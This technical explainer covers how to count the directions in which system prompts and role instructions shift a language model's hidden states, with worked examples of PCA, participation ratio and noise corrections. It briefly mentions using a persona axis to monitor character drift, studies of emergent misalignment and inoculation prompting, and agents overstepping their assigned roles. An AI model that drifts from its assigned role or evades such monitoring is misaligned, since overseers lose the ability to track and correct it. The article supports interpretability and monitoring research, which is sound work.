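# Effective dimensionality of hidden-state shifts caused by system prompts and role instructions

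## What does a system prompt change inside a model?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a large language model to set how the model should behave, such as by keeping answers short, declining legal questions or talking like a pirate. The prompt changes the activity inside the network as the model processes the conversation, but it does not change the weights, the numbers fixed by training. Researchers can record this activity as long lists of numbers. Recordings from a few hundred prompts form a cloud of points in a space of several thousand dimensions. The cloud's effective dimensionality is, loosely, the number of independent directions in which it spreads substantially. That number would be close to the number of prompts if every instruction shifted the activity in its own direction, but it could also be only a handful.

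### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the model, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, which it calls the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. Small models have a width of some hundreds, while the width of large models can reach the tens of thousands.

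Every token has its own stream. An instruction at the top of a conversation can affect later tokens only through attention, the part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens' streams into later ones. Adding a system prompt before a question changes the hidden states of the question's tokens but not the tokens themselves. Some of that change may have little to do with what the prompt means. For example, the extra text also moves the question to a later position in the sequence. The shift caused by a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the prompt's meaning affects the model.

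Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If the whole space were rotated, and the weights that read from it and write to it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. No individual number in a hidden state therefore has special standing. That is a good reason to count directions, meaning weighted combinations of all *d* numbers, rather than how many individual numbers changed, since nearly all of them will have changed.

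### System prompts and role instructions

A model processes a system prompt as tokens, like the rest of its input. A chat template, which is a fixed format, joins the system prompt, the user's message and a marker for the start of the reply into one sequence. The model learns during training to prioritize some instructions over others. For instance, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme that gives every instruction an authority level, with the higher level taking priority when two conflict.

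A role instruction is a prompt, or part of one, that states who the model should be, such as a ghost, a tax consultant or the code reviewer on a team. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation of why this works. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, and to do that well it has to simulate the many characters who appear there. Post-training then refines one character, the helpful Assistant, the one users normally meet. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this explanation is, but it suggests a geometry in which the Assistant is one location among many and a role instruction pushes the model from there to another.

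### From one prompt to a shift vector

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, measured such pushes in teams of language-model agents that write software together, where each agent has a job such as chief executive or reviewer. Their recipe is about as simple as these things get. They took *N* task descriptions and ran the model on each one twice, once alone and once with the role instruction added. At one chosen layer they read the hidden state of the last token in both runs. Then they subtracted and averaged:

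$$v_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_n^{\,r} - h_n^{\,\varnothing}\right)$$

Here $h_n^{\,r}$ is the hidden state for task *n* with the instruction for role *r*, and $h_n^{\,\varnothing}$ is the hidden state for the same task without it. The shift vector is the average difference between the two over *N* tasks. A task about databases contributes its database content to both hidden states, so much of that content cancels in the subtraction. As *N* grows, averaging shrinks the effects peculiar to one task and keeps those that are consistent across tasks. However, the average doesn't show how widely individual tasks vary around it.

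Researchers fill in the details of the recipe differently, and their choice of token position matters most. At the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, the hidden state can reflect the whole instruction and question but none of the answer. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which studies how training on insecure code alters a model's personas, measures hidden states there. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead average over all the tokens of the reply, so their vectors also reflect the words the model wrote in character. A vector for a pirate role, for example, would combine the pirate's vocabulary with whatever made the model choose it.

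The measured effect of a system prompt depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) gave three open models no system message, but each model's chat template still added its own wrapper around the input, so the baseline was the template's default rather than the bare input. *Under Pressure* (2026), which studies emotional framing in small models, measures every condition against a calm one and therefore describes all its geometry as calm-relative.

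### From many prompts to a matrix

Lu and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They used another language model to help create 275 roles and to write five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, they asked the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 replies per role. A judge model then checked whether each reply was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the remaining replies to get a role vector. Because they averaged full role-play separately from partial role-play, in which the model still mentions being an AI, one role could yield two vectors. The total ranged from 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model.

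The next step is to stack the vectors into a matrix *X* with one row per prompt or role and one column for each of the *d* numbers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* recorded 4,096 numbers per persona at each of 94 layers, which gives 94 such matrices.

Role vectors, which are average states, and shift vectors, which are differences between two averages, give the same picture of how prompts differ from one another. Subtracting the same baseline *b* from every vector also lowers their mean by *b*, so *b* cancels when the mean is subtracted from each vector. The choice of baseline therefore moves the cloud of vectors without changing its shape. This holds only if the vectors are not rescaled between the two subtractions. *Under Pressure* scales each of its seven condition vectors to length one before subtracting the mean, so the shape of its cloud does depend on what it used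 as the calm baseline.

### Principal components and centring

Principal component analysis is the standard way to find the directions in which a cloud extends. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as a search for the direction along which the points have the largest variance, then for the direction with the largest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on until no variance is left. The computation goes through the covariance matrix, which Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, write as

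$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\,(X - \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^{\top})^{\top}(X - \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^{\top})$$

where *n* is the number of rows, $\bar{x}$ is the mean row, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that copies the mean onto every row so that it can come off. The principal components are the eigenvectors of *S*, the directions that satisfy $Sv_j = \lambda_j v_j$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along its direction, and $\lambda_j$ divided by the sum of them all is that direction's share. The list of eigenvalues, largest first, is the spectrum. The signs are arbitrary: if some component has ghosts at one end and consultants at the other, which end counts as positive is an accident of the software.

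Centring subtracts the mean of the shift vectors from each one. The mean is the movement that all the prompts have in common, and what remains is the variation among them. An invented example with three prompts and a model whose hidden states have only two numbers shows how much centring matters.

| Prompt | Shift vector | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate | (11, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Tutor | (8, 0) | (−2, 0) |
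| Poet | (11, −3) | (1, −3) |

The mean shift is (10, 0). Without centring, the squared entries add up to 306 in the first column and 18 in the second, so the leading direction is horizontal and accounts for 94% of the total. This direction only captures the movement to the right that all three prompts share. With centring, the sums become 6 and 18. The leading direction is now vertical, accounts for 75% of the variance, and separates the pirate from the poet. Centring therefore changes the apparent dimensionality of the same three shifts from almost one to clearly two.

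The example was constructed to show this effect, but the tendency is general. In *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, Honeine (2014) starts from the identity $C_c = C - \mu\mu^{\top}$, where $\mu$ is the mean, $C$ is the uncentred matrix of average products and $C_c$ is its centred counterpart. The uncentred matrix therefore has an extra term that lies entirely along the mean, and Honeine proves a bound showing that its first eigenvector tends to line up with the mean. Kim and You give a condition under which this must happen, which compares the squared length of the mean, times the number of prompts, with the gap between the cloud's largest and smallest spread. Here the two values are 300 and 12, which is enough to guarantee that the first uncentred direction nearly coincides with the mean. More prompts make the condition easier to meet.

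Kim and You show that analyses with and without centring return the same directions if the mean is parallel to the first centred component. This may be the case for role instructions. They might all push the model away from its default character and differ mainly in how far, in which case the shared shift and the main variation would lie along the same line. Lu and colleagues call the contrast between the default state and the mean of the role vectors the Assistant Axis, but one has to measure how closely it matches their first component.

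The uncentred analysis is still useful because the movement common to all prompts is a real effect of prompting, but it is a poor measure of how many ways prompts differ. Readers have to check whether a paper centred its data, because software tools treat the mean differently. Kim and You note that ready-made covariance functions subtract the mean automatically, while singular value decomposition, the usual shortcut when *d* is large, does not. Jolliffe and Cadima complain that some fields use the term "singular value decomposition" only for the uncentred version.

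### What "few directions" would mean

The number of directions the shifts span has to be compared with the number of prompts, not with the width of the model. A centred set of *n* points spans at most *n* − 1 directions, however wide the model is. Seven conditions can therefore give at most six directions, and it would be uninformative to call that few compared with the model's thousands of dimensions.

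For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/64. Three hundred unrelated shifts of equal length would therefore spread their variance fairly evenly over 299 directions, with about a third of a percent in each. If ten directions held most of the variance instead, the shifts would have much in common, and ten coordinates plus the mean shift would approximate any one of them fairly well. The cutoff for "most" is a convention, and it differs between measures of dimensionality.

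One practical reason to measure the dimensionality of these shifts is monitoring. Anthropic, where several of the Assistant Axis researchers work, presents the axis as a way to detect a model drifting out of its usual character during a conversation. Tracking a model's position along one axis takes little compute, but it will miss some important departures from that character if capturing them requires five or fifty dimensions.

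A small set of directions would also help compare prompts. Two prompts with quite different wording may put a model in much the same state, and that state may predict behaviour better than the wording does. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests a version of this idea. Inoculation prompting means training a model on bad behaviour under a prompt that openly asks for it, to keep the behaviour from spreading to other settings. The paper uses the similarity of hidden states to predict which later system prompts bring the behaviour back. It measures hidden states and behaviour on separate sets of questions, so that shared question content cannot produce a match between them.

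The most ambitious use of these shifts would be to replace a prompt with a vector. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Yang and colleagues steered their agents with the shift vectors described above, increasing the strength whenever a small classifier judged that an agent was taking on another agent's role. In one of their two software teams, the number of runs in which an agent overstepped its role fell from 987 to 132. But the role instruction stayed in the prompt, so the vector reinforced the text rather than replacing it. To replace the prompt, a single vector would have to fit the shift about equally well on every question, and whatever it left out would have to matter little to the output. Measuring variance isn't enough to check the second condition, because a direction along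 which prompts hardly differ may still have a large effect on the output.

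## How are the directions counted, and why do the counts differ?

The spectrum of a few hundred prompts is a list of a few hundred variances, which is awkward to compare between models, so researchers reduce it to one number. Common ways of doing this can give 3 directions or 22 for the same spectrum. Published counts also differ because the spectrum depends on how many prompts a study used, how many replies it averaged for each prompt, and whether the data included a few unusually large coordinates.

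### Four measures

Let $p_j = \lambda_j / \sum_i \lambda_i$ be the share of component *j*, with the largest first. The PC1 share is simply $p_1$. The threshold count at a level *t*, such as 70%, is the smallest number of components whose shares add up to at least *t*:

$$k_t = \min\{k : p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge t\}$$

This count is the easiest to explain, but the analyst has to choose the cut-off *t*. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice (2020) describes the usual cut-offs of 80% and 90% as simple and often arbitrary.

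The participation ratio needs no cut-off:

$$PR = \frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

If *D* components have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio equals *D*. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out that it has an advantage over the ordinary rank of a matrix, because one extra component with a tiny variance raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio. Oskin (2026) notes in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that the measure came to language models from physics and neuroscience.

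The entropy rank starts from the Shannon entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, and converts it into an equivalent number of equal components:

$$ER = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

Del Giudice shows that these measures belong to one family, $N_q = (\sum_j p_j^q)^{1/(1-q)}$. The entropy rank is the limit as *q* approaches 1, the participation ratio is the case *q* = 2, and $1/p_1$ is the limit as *q* goes to infinity. A higher *q* gives large components more weight, so the entropy rank is never below the participation ratio, which is never below $1/p_1$. The measures can differ widely in real data. For 617,180 Americans scored on 30 personality facets, Del Giudice gets 17.5, 10.8 and 4.4, respectively. He recommends the entropy rank for general use and the participation ratio as a cautious lower estimate.

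### One spectrum, seven answers

To see how the counts can differ, suppose the first four components hold 50%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the variance, and twenty more hold 1% each.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 share | largest share | 50% |
| Threshold count at 70% | 50 + 15 + 10 = 75 | 3 |
| Threshold count at 90% | 80 + 10 × 1 = 90 | 14 |
| Threshold count at 98% | 80 + 18 × 1 = 98 | 22 |
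| Participation ratio | 1 / 0.287 | 3.5 |
| Entropy rank from variances | exp(1.93) | 6.9 |
| Entropy rank from singular values | exp(2.92) | 18.5 |

The threshold count rises quickly once it reaches the flat tail, where each further percentage point of variance requires another component. The tail barely affects the participation ratio, because its twenty components contribute only 0.002 of the 0.287 in the denominator, but they contribute nearly half of the entropy. Chun and colleagues report a rule of thumb that the participation ratio usually gives the number of components needed to hold 70 to 80% of the variance. The rule works here, since three components hold 75% and four hold 80%.

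The cloud has a participation ratio of 3.5, but it doesn't fit in a space of three or four dimensions, because a fifth of its variance is outside the first four components. None of these measures detects curvature either. Points spaced evenly around a circle differ only in their angle, but their participation ratio is 2.

### What "effective rank" refers to

The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to different inputs. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) wanted a version of matrix rank that varies smoothly, so that standard numerical methods could minimize it. They defined it as the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values. This definition gives 18.5 for the centred data matrix *X* and 6.9 for its covariance matrix. The singular values of the covariance matrix are the variances $\lambda_j = \sigma_j^2/(n-1)$, where $\sigma_j$ are the singular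 values of *X*. The results differ so much because taking the square root of the variances makes large and small components closer in relative size. PC1 has fifty times the variance of a tail component but only about seven times its singular value.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) computes the effective rank of the residual stream from singular values. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) computes effective rank from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, then divides by the number of eigenvalues, which gives a fraction between 0 and 1. The invented spectrum would score 0.29 with 24 eigenvalues, but 0.03 if it came from a sample large enough to have 275 eigenvalues, most of them zero.

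The participation ratio has the same problem. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, apply its formula to singular values instead of variances, which would give 13.2 for the invented spectrum. They also use the term "effective rank" when they discuss participation ratios. Without a formula, a reader therefore can't tell whether the "effective rank" of this spectrum would be 3.5, 6.9, 13.2 or 18.5.

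### How one large component fixes the participation ratio

The sum of the squared shares includes $p_1^2$, so it can't be smaller than $p_1^2$. It can't be larger than $p_1$ either, because replacing one factor in each square by the largest share gives $p_1 \sum_j p_j = p_1$. Taking reciprocals gives

$$\frac{1}{p_1} \;\le\; PR \;\le\; \frac{1}{p_1^2}$$

When PC1 explains a large share of the variance, a low participation ratio mostly restates that share and adds little evidence that the other directions are few. A PC1 share of 90% limits the participation ratio to between 1.11 and 1.23, and a share of 50% limits it to between 2 and 4. At 20%, the range is 5 to 25, so the ratio adds much more information.

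The entropy rank has no such ceiling. If PC1 holds half the variance and 200 other components share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 3.98 but the entropy rank is 28. Another way to limit the effect of a dominant component is to remove it and rescale the remaining shares to total 100%. In the invented spectrum, this leaves components with 30%, 20% and 10% of the variance and twenty with 2% each, and the participation ratio nearly doubles, to 6.8.

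### What the number of prompts allows

Small samples pull the counts down well before they reach the ceiling of *n* − 1, and pure noise shows by how much.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* uses a convenient form of the participation ratio. The paper takes the inner product $G_{ij}$ of every pair of centred persona vectors, then divides the squared sum of the diagonal entries by the sum of all the squared entries. Now suppose that the vectors contain only independent Gaussian noise, with variance 1 in each of *d* coordinates. A diagonal entry averages *d*, so the numerator is about $(nd)^2$. The square of a diagonal entry averages *d*(*d* + 2), and the square of an off-diagonal entry averages *d*. Adding up *n* of the first and *n*(*n* − 1) of the second gives *nd*(*n* + *d* + 1), and therefore

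$$PR_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{nd}{n+d+1}$$

For 275 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 258. (Centring replaces *n* with *n* − 1, which barely changes the result.) The true value is 4,096, because the noise has equal variance in every direction.

Chun and colleagues derive a more general law for data with structure. The reciprocal of the measured participation ratio is approximately the reciprocal of the true one, plus one over the number of rows, plus one over the number of columns. The column term matters in neuroscience because an electrode reaches only some of the neurons. In a language model, researchers can record every coordinate, so only the row term matters. With 275 prompts as rows, a true value of 10 would be measured as 9.6, a true value of 50 as 42, and a true value of 500 as 177. The law is an approximation for large samples and fairly uniform data, but it implies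 that low counts from a few hundred prompts are roughly right and that high counts should be read as lower limits.

The error comes from terms that compare a prompt with itself. These make up one in *n* terms in the sum of squared inner products, but would be negligible with an unlimited number of prompts. Chun and colleagues correct for this by averaging only over products in which all the prompts are different, which requires at least four prompts. In simulations with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested it on a Llama 3 model reading 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected measure fell far below the corrected one but preserved the overall pattern across layers. Comparing layers within a study is therefore safer than comparing absolute counts between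 studies.

Del Giudice finds the same downward bias in the entropy rank and recommends shrinkage methods, which lower the largest estimated variances and raise the smallest. Del Giudice also warns against comparing groups of unequal size without a correction. Lu and colleagues' smallest and largest sets have 377 and 463 role vectors. By the approximate law above, this difference has little effect if the true dimensionality is 10, since the measured values would be 9.7 and 9.8. If it were 300, they would be 167 and 182, and two identical models would appear to differ. These corrections matter when the list is used to represent all the roles a model could play, but they aren't needed if the question concerns only the roles on the list.

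### Noise adds a tail

Too few replies per prompt cause the opposite error. A measured role vector is the true vector plus sampling error from the particular replies averaged. The variance of this sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of independent replies. The sampling error usually points in a different direction for each role, so it spreads over most of the available dimensions and gives the spectrum a long, low tail.

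Suppose that noise contributes a fifth of the total variance and spreads evenly over 250 directions outside the 24 of the invented spectrum:

| Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 share | 50% | 40% |
| Threshold count at 70% | 3 | 12 |
| Threshold count at 90% | 14 | 149 |
| Participation ratio | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Entropy rank from variances | 6.9 | 23 |
| Entropy rank from singular values | 18.5 | 205 |

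The participation ratio is least affected by noise because it gives little weight to small components, but this means it also misses real ones. The 90% count and the singular-value version of the entropy rank mostly measure the noise. Too few prompts lower the counts and too few replies raise them, so a study with both problems could produce a plausible number by accident.

### Comparing the spectrum with noise

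One way to separate structure from noise is to work out what the spectrum would look like with no structure in it. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) traces this idea, parallel analysis, to Horn in 1965, and the popular version that shuffles the data to Buja and Eyuboglu in 1992. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets out the shuffling version as an algorithm, which for role vectors would run as follows:

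1. Centre the matrix, with one row per role and one column per coordinate.
2. Shuffle the entries of each column separately. Every coordinate keeps its values, but they land on random roles.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix. Repeat the shuffle, 19 times by default.
4. Keep the first component if its singular value exceeds the largest singular value of every shuffled matrix. Then compare the second with the shuffled seconds, and so on, and stop at the first failure.

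With 19 shuffles, a matrix without structure has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing the first comparison.

Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, explains that this works because shuffling destroys the patterns that columns share but leaves the noise unchanged. Dobriban proves that the method reliably finds the large components in certain high-dimensional models but misses smaller ones. It misses them because a shuffled column keeps all of its variance, including the part that came from PC1. If PC1 holds half the variance, the shuffled matrix contains that half as extra noise, which raises the threshold for every other component. Statisticians call this shadowing. According to *Nonparametric Identification*, even the improved versions of parallel analysis remain sensitive to very large components.

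Parallel analysis has a further problem with hidden states, because its result depends on the coordinates in which the model stores them, and the residual stream has no privileged basis. If a researcher first rotates the space so that each coordinate is a principal component, the cloud keeps its shape, but parallel analysis reports no components at all. Shuffling leaves the variance of each column unchanged, and the leading component of a matrix always has at least as much variance as its most variable column, which after the rotation is PC1. PC1 therefore can't have more variance than the leading component of the shuffled data.

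Random-matrix theory offers a baseline that needs no shuffling. For *n* vectors of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of *d* coordinates, the Marchenko–Pastur theorem of 1967 gives the limits between which the non-zero variances fall when *n* and *d* are both large. In the form that *Computational Information Geometry for Binary Classification of High-Dimensional Random Tensors* uses, they are

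$$\lambda_{\pm} = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{c}\right)^2, \qquad c = d/n$$

For 275 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, *c* is 14.9 and the upper edge is 23.6 $\sigma^2$, or 0.58% of the total variance. Any component with a larger share exceeds the level expected from noise, and all 24 in the invented spectrum would. The theorem concerns infinitely large matrices, but *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis* applies it to neurons that fire independently and finds it a good approximation for finite matrices.

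The calculation is weak because it assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction. A language model's replies vary far more along some directions, such as those related to topic or length, than along others. If the same noise filled only 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, the upper edge would rise to 1.2% of the total, and the twenty small components would no longer exceed it. Shuffling the role labels among the replies to each question, while keeping the replies intact, would give a more suitable baseline because it preserves how the noise varies across directions and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

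A component can also clear the edge while its direction remains poorly known. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* quotes a result by Johnstone and Lu for a single component in otherwise even noise. If $\omega$ is the component's variance divided by the noise variance in one direction, the squared cosine between the estimated and the true direction tends to

$$\frac{\omega^2 - c}{\omega^2 + c\,\omega}$$

or to zero if $\omega^2$ is below *c*. With 275 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, a component ten times as strong as the noise in one direction gets a squared cosine of only 0.34. At a hundred times, it gets 0.87. This matters most to anyone who wants to use a component for steering, since steering needs the direction as well as the count.

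### Splitting the questions in two

A second remedy removes the noise instead of modelling it. It relies on the fact that errors from separate sets of replies are unrelated.

1. Divide the questions at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute a role vector from each half. For role *r*, these are $x_r^A = \mu_r + \varepsilon_r^A$ and $x_r^B = \mu_r + \varepsilon_r^B$, where $\mu_r$ is the true role vector and $\varepsilon$ is the error.
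3. Centre the two sets separately and compute the covariance between them:

$$S_{AB} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} x_r^A \,(x_r^B)^{\top}$$

4. Average $S_{AB}$ with its transpose to make it symmetric, and find its eigenvalues.

An ordinary covariance matrix multiplies each error by itself, which always adds variance, whereas $S_{AB}$ multiplies it by an unrelated error, and over many roles these products tend to cancel. Eigenvalues that reflect only noise therefore scatter around zero. About half of them are negative, and their size gives a rough idea of how large a positive eigenvalue must be to reflect more than noise. The procedure also treats role-specific reactions to particular questions as noise, so it counts only differences between roles that appear in both halves of the questions.

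Chun and colleagues use the same technique in their corrected participation ratio. It needs only two measurements, and each product takes one factor from each. Their proof requires the errors in the two measurements to be independent, so the correction does not remove any error common to both. If both halves used the same five system prompts that Lu and colleagues wrote for each role, a quirk of the wording would appear in both and be mistaken for a feature of the role. Splitting the prompts as well as the questions would avoid this.

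### Resampling the prompts

Even a noise-free count could depend on a few unusual prompts. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* checks for this by recomputing the participation ratio on 60 random draws, each containing 80% of its 1,000 personas. The range of the results shows how sensitive the count is to the choice of personas. Each draw uses the same personas for all three versions of the model, so a difference between versions can't come from a difference in prompts. The ranges don't cover variation between training runs, because the paper has only one run for each kind of fine-tuning.

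The personas are drawn without replacement, which is the right choice here. The usual bootstrap draws with replacement, so it would select some personas several times and leave out about 37% of them. Duplicates add no new directions, so the count would be too low.

A related check is to repeat the calculation for 50 prompts, then 100, then 150, and plot the results. If the curve is still climbing at the full sample, the count reflects the sample size more than the model. Neither check can reveal a bias in the original list, because every subsample is drawn from that list. Testing how strongly PC1 depends on which prompts a study includes requires different lists.

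### Coordinates with very large values

Some transformers produce massive activations, values in a few coordinates that dwarf all the others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect in the middle layers of ten open models reading Wikipedia articles. The first principal component of the individual tokens' hidden states held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance:

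| Model | PC1 share |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |

A PC1 share of 97% caps the participation ratio at 1.06 by the bound above, whatever else the hidden states contain. Earlier research cited by Delisle and Tan found that these values can be largely independent of the input, and linked them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Such a PC1 has little to do with the text's content. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds the same pattern across models. In models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two components are enough to reach 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models whose activations grow gradually need hundreds.

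These figures are for individual tokens. Huge values affect role vectors less, because centring removes any value that is the same for every role. But even a small percentage difference between roles can be large in absolute terms. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A 1% difference between two roles in a coordinate at 8,000 would be 80, more than the largest value in the Llama model. A single token can also affect the average over a reply. One token with a value of 8,000 in a 400-token reply moves the average for that coordinate by 20.

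PC1 probably reflects an outlier and not a difference in character if one or two of the 4,096 coordinates account for nearly all of its squared length, which is easy to check. Leaving out the tokens that carry the large values sometimes solves the problem. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position in each text, the PC1 share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

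Reporting the variance outside PC1 separately also helps. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state using a small number of learned features. For Qwen-2.5-7B, these explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside PC1. A set of role directions that explains 95% of the total variance could similarly miss much of the variance outside PC1.

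### What rescaling changes

Multiplying every vector by the same number changes none of the four measures, so a layer with larger hidden states does not get a higher count for that reason alone. Two other kinds of rescaling do change the counts.

Scaling each vector to length one leaves only differences in direction, which is useful if PC1 mainly separates long vectors from short ones. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) tests for that by correlating PC1 with vector length and then repeating the analysis on vectors of length one. Scaling doesn't reliably deal with outlier coordinates, though. A vector dominated by a massive activation still points almost entirely along that coordinate after scaling, and if only some of the vectors have one, PC1 may still separate them from the rest.

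The other option is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is equivalent to using correlations instead of covariances. If there are 100 uncorrelated coordinates, one with a variance of 99 and the rest with a variance of 1, the PC1 share is 50% and the participation ratio is about 4. After rescaling, all the coordinates have equal variance, and the participation ratio is 100. Del Giudice recommends rescaling when the units are arbitrary, as with age and income, and leaves the choice to the researcher when differences in scale are meaningful. The coordinates of a hidden state share a common scale, and the model's later layers respond to their actual sizes. Rescaling stops an outlier coordinate from dominating, but it also magnifies coordinates that barely vary and may contain mostly noise, and it makes the result depend on the choice of basis.

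Counts from scaled and unscaled data are not interchangeable. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components hold 40 to 90% of the variance in hidden states with about 5,000 coordinates, but it first scales every state to length one. Without that step, the figure could be quite different, particularly in a model with massive activations.

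## How many directions separate prompted roles and traits?

In the January 2026 version of a study later presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Lu and colleagues found that only 4 to 19 principal components explain 70% of the variance in several hundred role vectors. Studies of character traits and reasoning styles also report a few dominant directions, but they used different methods to build their vectors and mostly used other measures.

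### 275 roles in three models

The role vectors come from 1,200 replies per role, generated with five system prompts and 240 shared questions, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list the 275 roles, which include ordinary characters (editor, gamer) and stranger ones (oracle, hive). Claude also wrote the system prompts, with instructions that each should bring out a different aspect of the role. For a programmer, one prompt might stress encyclopedic knowledge of programming languages and another a love of debugging. The researchers intended the questions to draw different answers from different characters, such as an acerbic one and a diplomatic one.

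GPT-4.1 mini scored each reply from 0 to 3. A refusal got 0, declining the role but offering to help got 1, showing some of the role's attributes while still identifying as an AI got 2, and full role-play got 3. For each role, the researchers used the hidden states at the middle layer to make one vector from the replies that scored 2 and another from those that scored 3. They kept a role only if at least one of these two groups had ten or more replies. Each model could produce at most 550 vectors, two per role. Gemma produced 448, Qwen 463 and Llama 377.

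After centring, 4 components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The maximum possible numbers of components are 447, 462 and 376 respectively, and unrelated vectors of equal length would need more than 200 to reach 70%. So the roles have a lot in common, even in Llama.

Two features of the design affect these counts in opposite ways. Gemma's 275 roles yielded 448 vectors, so at least 173 roles must have contributed both a full and a partial vector. The same reasoning gives at least 188 roles in Qwen and 102 in Llama. Each pair contains the same contrast, whether the model still presents itself as an AI, and repeating it adds variance along whatever direction represents it, which lowers the count. The vectors also differ in sample size, since one may be based on ten replies and another on more than a thousand. If the replies are independent, a vector built from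 ten has 120 times the sampling variance of one built from all 1,200, and this noise raises the count. Llama has the fewest pairs and the highest count, which would fit the first effect, but three models are too few to tell.

The number of directions is small in all three models, but the directions themselves are only partly shared. In all three, PC1 separates fantastical characters from roles close to the usual assistant. PC2 in Qwen and Llama runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs, and the roles' positions along it correlate at 0.89 between the two models. Gemma's PC2 instead runs from chefs and bartenders to theorists and synthesizers. For PC3, the correlation between Qwen and Llama is only 0.56, and Gemma's component is almost unrelated to either.

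### Why the same directions cover much less of ordinary chat

Lu and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in everyday use lies in persona space. In 18,777 assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, the persona components explain between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in hidden states, depending on the model. This is compatible with a handful of components explaining 70%, because the two percentages have different denominators.

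Let *P* be the projection onto the chosen persona components, and let $S_{\text{roles}}$ and $S_{\text{chat}}$ be the covariance matrices of the role vectors and of the chat replies. The trace, written tr, adds up the variance over all directions. The two shares are then

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P\,S_{\text{roles}})}{\operatorname{tr}(S_{\text{roles}})} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P\,S_{\text{chat}})}{\operatorname{tr}(S_{\text{chat}})}$$

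Suppose the role vectors have 10 units of variance, 7 of them along the persona components. Suppose chat replies have the same variance plus another 20 units in other directions, from differences in topic, language and format. The persona components' share of the variance then falls from 70% to 23%, although the number of directions that separate roles hasn't changed. Role vectors contain little of this extra variance because every role answered the same questions and averaging removed most of what was peculiar to each reply.

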